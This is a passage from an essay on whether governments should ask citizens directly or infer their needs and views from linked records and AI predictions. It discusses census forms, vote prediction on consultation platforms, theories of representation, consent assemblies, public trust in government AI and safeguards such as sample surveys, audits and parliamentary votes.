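People don't always notice the problems that affect them, though. A tenant can't taste lead in her water, so a list of old pipes is better evidence than her opinion of the water. People also make mistakes about themselves, or have reasons not to answer truthfully. The US Census Bureau's scientists trusted records over people's own answers about citizenship, and British statisticians measured migration better from the journeys people made than from their stated plans.

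Preferences pose a deeper difficulty, because the way people are asked partly determines their answer. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that people may vote one way in public and another in secret, and it isn't obvious which vote is the real one. The result also depends on the rule for adding up the answers. In their example, seven voters rank three candidates. Four prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to B to A. If each voter names a favourite, A wins with four votes out of seven. If each gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, B wins by nine points to eight, even though the rankings are the same.

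When a government asks people what they want, the asking can partly shape what they want. This is a reason not to take polls at face value, and at least as strong a reason for caution about prediction, because a model learns from answers to particular questions and its predictions reflect any effect the wording had on those answers. A real respondent can also object that the question is a bad one. Revel and Pénigaud seem right to conclude that officials should use an inferred public will as a compass, to suggest a direction, and should never let it bind anyone.

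### Choosing how to be described

Asking a woman about her ethnicity lets her decide which word applies, whereas an answer that an office copies from a clinic's file may have been chosen by a receptionist.

Forms also limit how people can describe themselves, because officials write the list of options and no list has room for everyone. Some descriptions, such as a claimant's income, shouldn't be up to the person. The case for letting people describe themselves is strong for identity and opinion, but weak where a description decides who gets money.

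Even when people take part in a consultation, software can infer some of their views. On online platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan used when it drew up rules for Uber, participants write short proposals and vote on one another's. Nobody has time to vote on thousands of proposals. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) assembled data from four consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million votes, or roughly 11 votes per participant. Platforms predict the missing votes. Polis fills in each one with the average of the votes the proposal received, then sorts people into groups with similar opinions.

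These predictions can be mostly right and still misdescribe the public. In an illustration by Lequeu and colleagues, a program predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly, yet estimated approval of one popular proposal drops from 80% to 40%. In a second example, everyone in group A supports one proposal and opposes another, while everyone in group B does the reverse. A program predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups. A standard fairness test that compares error rates would not detect a problem, because the rates are equal, even though the program has erased the disagreement that the consultation was meant to reveal.

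Lequeu and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, consensus distortion. For each proposal, an analyst finds the largest gap between any group's predicted and real approval, then averages those gaps over all the proposals. In the example the result is 50 percentage points, about the most that random guessing could produce. Among the existing methods they tested, those with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the pattern of opinion. Accuracy was also unequal in the Brazilian experiment, where Gudiño-Rosero found that the models were more accurate for volunteers who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

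The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains the philosopher Wendy Salkin's idea of an informal representative, somebody whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected or appointed them. The audience confers the role by taking the person's word for what the group wants. Salkin had human spokesmen in mind, some of whom don't know they have the role, but an official who takes an AI persona's complaint as the view of small-business owners is doing much the same thing. The owners may never learn that an official treated the persona as their spokesman, so they may have no chance to disown it.

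### A chance to refuse or to correct

A person who is asked a question at least learns what the government wants to know. She can leave the answer blank or explain that the question is based on a mistake.

A compulsory census does not obtain a respondent's consent, because the state can fine her for refusing. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An answer given under threat of a fine is not freely given. Neither the census nor record linkage respects people's consent, so defenders of the census can't claim consent as an advantage over linkage. A respondent also can't easily correct her census answer years later, once statisticians have removed her name.

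The form does let everybody see at the same time that the government is collecting information, which is less valuable than consent but still useful. West Germans could organise a boycott of the 1983 census because millions of households were about to receive the same questions in the same weeks. An office that links files needs nothing from the people in them, so those people never get an occasion to refuse together.

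A government could imitate asking by announcing each linkage in advance and letting people withdraw their records. But those who withdrew would differ from those who stayed, which would bias the figures as it would in a voluntary census.

The argument holds without that qualification when the decision is about one person. As the case of the mistaken car in Hyderabad showed, asking takes little effort, and a wrong refusal can deprive a family of years of food.

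### Whether officials have to answer for what they do

Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book still sets the terms of political theorists' long-running debate about what it means to act for other people. She started from the plain meaning of "represent", which is to make present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her answer to the old question of whether representatives should follow voters' wishes or their own judgement. Representatives must promote voters' interests, but must also treat voters as people capable of action and judgement. They need not always do what voters want, but voters' wishes must still be "potentially there and potentially relevant", so that voters could object to what their representatives do in their name.

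A benevolent official with perfect records could satisfy half of this by promoting people's interests extremely well, while giving them no opportunity to object.

Answering to people can mean explaining oneself to them or being punished by them, a distinction the encyclopedia credits to the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Asking people publicly helps with both. Suppose 70% of the replies to a consultation oppose closing a hospital. The minister may close it anyway, but she will have to say why, and voters can punish her at the next election. If her department had only an internal prediction of 70% opposition, nobody outside it would know there was anything to explain.

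Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that predicted votes would be a poor substitute for real ones even if the predictions were accurate. They list six values that democratic procedures serve. Three don't depend on the quality of the decisions. Voting affirms citizens' equal standing, gives them control over those who act on their behalf, and lets them take part in political life, which many philosophers consider good in itself. The other three are useful results: opponents find compromises they can live with, people change one another's minds, and decisions draw on what many people know.

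Accurate prediction fails most of these tests. The losers of a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result, whereas the losers of a predicted vote would have to trust a model that nobody can fully inspect. A citizen whose software votes for her hasn't taken part in the decision. A model that extrapolates from last year's survey treats her opinions as fixed, so she never gets to meet an opponent and be partly persuaded. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that a program that finds a consensus without people deliberating skips the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. Gudiño-Rosero, who is more hopeful about digital representatives, also fears "political deskilling", in which people who trust their agents stop trying to understand what they are voting for.

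These arguments are persuasive about votes and consultations, but they have little bearing on census questions such as how many bedrooms a home has, so defending the census form requires a different argument. A household that answers that question gains no say over housing policy, because counting people isn't consulting them. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that equality and control matter most where the state uses its coercive power.

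Officials can look after a group's interests without hearing from its members. The Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* describes Edmund Burke's theory of virtual representation. In the eighteenth century, Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Burke held that Bristol's members represented it because both towns shared an interest in trade. A modern official might similarly argue that records of people like you can represent you. Both arguments leave people without a way to hold those who represent them to account. Birmingham's merchants, for example, could not have voted out Bristol's members for neglecting their town.

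### A state that needs its citizens

The most ambitious claim for asking people is that it keeps governments dependent on them. This claim draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Votes give citizens visible control, but a state also relies on them, less visibly, for taxes, work, soldiers and everyday compliance with the law, so it has to keep them reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue need their taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less.

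Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could have the same effect nearly everywhere. If machines produced most of the wealth, ran the offices and staffed the police, a government could ignore its citizens with little consequence to itself, even if elections continued. This could happen without anyone seizing power, if each ministry simply replaced people with cheaper machines. They expect that consultations and protests would lose their force once a state could predict resistance and no longer needed its citizens' cooperation.

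Their argument also applies to census forms, which they do not discuss. A government that needs answers has to persuade people to give them, so it promises confidentiality, explains its questions and sends staff to people's homes. It does not have to do this when it can get the same facts from records.

Still, being able to refuse a census form gives people little leverage over their government, and using that leverage tends to hurt them. A suburb whose residents refuse to answer gets less money and perhaps less representation. When response rates fell in New Zealand, ministers looked for a way to do without the form rather than bargain with the people who hadn't answered. Denmark gave up its form in 1981 and is still a democracy. Its government needs Danes' taxes and relies on them to report when they move.

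By itself, the end of a census is weak evidence of disempowerment. The theory is about the combined effect of many such changes, and it is mostly a forecast. The comparison with oil states supports it only loosely, since those states differ from others in many ways. But the theory does give a reason to consider these changes together, because a country whose statistics, benefits, policing and consultations no longer depended on anyone's cooperation would be in a different position from Denmark.

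### What asking costs

If 25 million households each spent 20 minutes on a census form, they would spend about 8.3 million hours in total, roughly a year's work for 4,900 people. That is not much time for a whole country over ten years, and complaints about compulsory questions are often more about irritation than time.

The burden is much heavier on people who need help, because they have to answer again and again. A woman who claims for rent, for food and for a disabled child may have to prove her poverty to three offices, each of which could have found the evidence in the others' files. She may also find this humiliating. Many applicants would rather not fill in the forms, even when governments defend them as a way of respecting people.

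Worse, asking tends to miss the people with most to say. Those who reply to consultations are often professionals with an interest in the subject. Those who don't apply for benefits include people who can't read the form, don't know it exists, or have given up. In Togo, applicants had to get through a text menu before anyone could estimate their poverty. A government that waits for people to speak will mostly hear from the confident, and may then believe it has listened. Because Lewisham didn't wait for a form, it found hundreds of families who qualified for free school meals.

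This is the best argument for inference, and none of the five claims refutes it. But it only supports using records to decide whom to approach. It doesn't justify letting records determine what those people need, or taking something away from them without speaking to them first. Whatever its other failings, South Korea's system rightly uses records to find people before asking them what they need.

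### Legal authority, individual consent and collective consent

A government that uses records without asking people needs another justification, usually a law. Parliament decides for everybody, so nobody drops out of the figures. Courts can also strike the law down. But a law passed for one purpose can stay in force long after officials have found other purposes for it, and most of the people it covers have never heard of it.

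Individual consent looks better in principle, and it worked in the Bangladeshi study of phone records, where researchers could ask each surveyed household. It works badly for files that an office collected years ago, because tracing everyone would be a project in itself. Kyi and colleagues describe further problems, mostly from the internet, where people click through so many consent notices that they stop reading them. Some people can't judge what they are agreeing to. One person's data also often reveals something about others, who had no say, as when a man's address file shows that he lives with his sister.

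Some engineers have proposed "predictive consent", in which software learns a person's attitude to privacy and answers the consent request for her. This doesn't solve the problem of not being asked, since she still wouldn't be. Kyi and colleagues object that the software would need a lot of private data, and that she wouldn't know what it had concluded.

One proposal is to seek consent collectively, through a "consent assembly" modelled on a citizens' assembly. Organisers would write to perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members from those who accepted, so that the group resembled the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. They might also balance it by attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from the organisation that wanted the data, its critics and independent experts. After discussion in small groups, they could accept the use, refuse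 it or attach conditions, such as a limit on how long anyone may keep the data. Only conclusions with at least 75% support would go forward. An authority that rejected a conclusion would have to explain why, and a new assembly would meet when the technology or the law changed.

Nobody has run such an assembly. Kyi and colleagues worked out the design using two invented cases, both about companies. In one, members let websites use visitors' data to improve their pages but not to experiment on the visitors. In the other, members refuse to let a start-up train an image generator on old photographs. A government could ask an assembly similar questions, such as whether hospital visits may be used as evidence of where someone lives.

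An assembly's approval is hard to call consent, because a citizen who would have refused has not consented even if 80 of its 100 members agree. Other people have decided for her, as they do in parliament, but she can't vote assembly members out. A group that makes up 1% of the population would also get only one seat in an assembly of 100, which is why Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular risks. The Māori claim to authority over Māori data is a stronger kind of collective consent, because it belongs to existing communities with their own leaders.

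An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point against randomly chosen assemblies in general. Following Dewey, it treats a public as a lasting group of people who share a problem and learn to act on it together. An assembly that meets for a few weekends is closer to a record of people's views at one moment. The essay's example is the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to make room for patients and donors' families. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept, and the essay argues that the long dispute made the compromise possible.

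Ten years is a long time to wait for a decision about a data feed. An assembly would probably be most useful as an adviser to parliament. Consultations on official statistics mostly attract people who use the statistics, and a randomly selected assembly that studied the question for a few days would add the views of people whose records are linked.

### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how 1,198 people in Britain reacted to learning that a government uses AI. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare applications and bail decisions. The researchers randomly assigned which version participants saw. One version described officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. Three more described those benefits but also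 warned that the state might become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

The version with only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate gain. It also made people feel less in control. Average agreement with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control" rose from 4.14 to 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7.

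The warnings had a much larger effect. Perceived loss of control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level for human officials. With the warning about dependence, 81.6% of participants felt a lack of control, up from 45.4%. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success", because good early results may encourage governments to expand a system whose drawbacks the public notices only later.

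The comparison is a little unfair to AI. The description of human officials did not warn of bribes, backlogs or prejudice, and such a warning might have lowered trust as well. Participants were also reacting to a page of text about hypothetical services, minutes after reading it. The experiment did not include a version in which AI did the work and people had a good way to appeal, so it can't show whether safeguards would restore the sense of control.

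Rising trust is poor evidence that nothing is lost when a government links records instead of asking people. A ministry that replaced a form with linked records might get excellent satisfaction scores while its citizens felt that the state had become more distant.

### Choosing safeguards

A census and a ration card need different safeguards. Where officials only publish totals, as with a census, the most valuable safeguard is a retained sample survey. Interviewers ask a random group the old questions every year, and statisticians compare the answers with the records. This catches errors that no complaint would reveal, such as those from an outdated model. It is worse at catching errors about small groups. A survey of 1,000 people includes about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for that group. To reduce that to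 five points, the office would have to interview about 385 members of the group. Finding that many by chance would take about 19,000 interviews, so the office has to look for them deliberately. The survey is also easy to cut from a budget, because in good years it seems only to confirm the records.

Notice before a decision matters a great deal to a family about to lose its food benefits, though it does nothing for a census. American law already requires something like it when agencies match files to cut off a federal benefit. The notice has to include the evidence. Telling the family "You own a vehicle" is almost useless, but giving them the registration number lets them prove a mistake quickly. Officials must also not treat a missing reply as an admission, because the letter may have gone to an old address or to someone who can't read it. They should visit the home before taking away anything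 essential.

**Access to one's linked record**, a seemingly obvious remedy for a wrong match, can expose another person's data. If an office has joined two women's files by mistake and sends one of them "her" record, she learns about the other woman's illnesses and debts. Statistics offices also remove names to protect people, and to show everyone their own record they would have to keep a way of putting the names back. That would recreate the personal profiles that worried the German court in 1983. Access makes sense in welfare systems, which hold the names anyway, provided that staff check identities carefully and disclose first the facts that count against the applicant. A statistics office can instead publish its sources, its rules and its error rates for different groups.

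An independent audit can be inexpensive. An auditor could pick 300 refused applications at random and send someone to check each one. If 1% or more of all refusals were wrong, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Telangana could have used 300 such visits to learn roughly how far to trust its software before it cancelled cards in bulk. The auditor would need a second sample, of people the system never listed, to learn whom it had missed.

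The auditor also needs the right to see the files without waiting for a scandal. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) explains that an absence of complaints proves little because an administration that solves its problems looks the same from outside as one that hides them. The paper also argues that the public record becomes less informative as the state gets better at handling things digitally. People can't complain about a record they don't know exists. Amnesty's year of work on Telangana's software shows how little an outsider can establish without access.

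A vote in parliament settles who has the authority to change the method. Without one, governments can make such changes as if they were technical matters. South Korea's government widened its search of personal records by decree, and the American proposal is a regulation that the next president could reverse. Legislators should vote when a government wants to stop asking the whole population a question, use records for a new purpose, or let an inference decide who gets a benefit, though they needn't vote on every new spelling rule.

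A vote in parliament doesn't prove that the public agrees or that the method works. West Germany's parliament passed its Census Act unanimously, and a boycott followed within months. Members of parliament can't easily judge a matching algorithm, and they have an interest in the result when the count decides how many seats there are. It would help if the law allowing officials to use the records expired after, say, six years. Ministers would then have to return to parliament with the survey and the audit before officials could continue.
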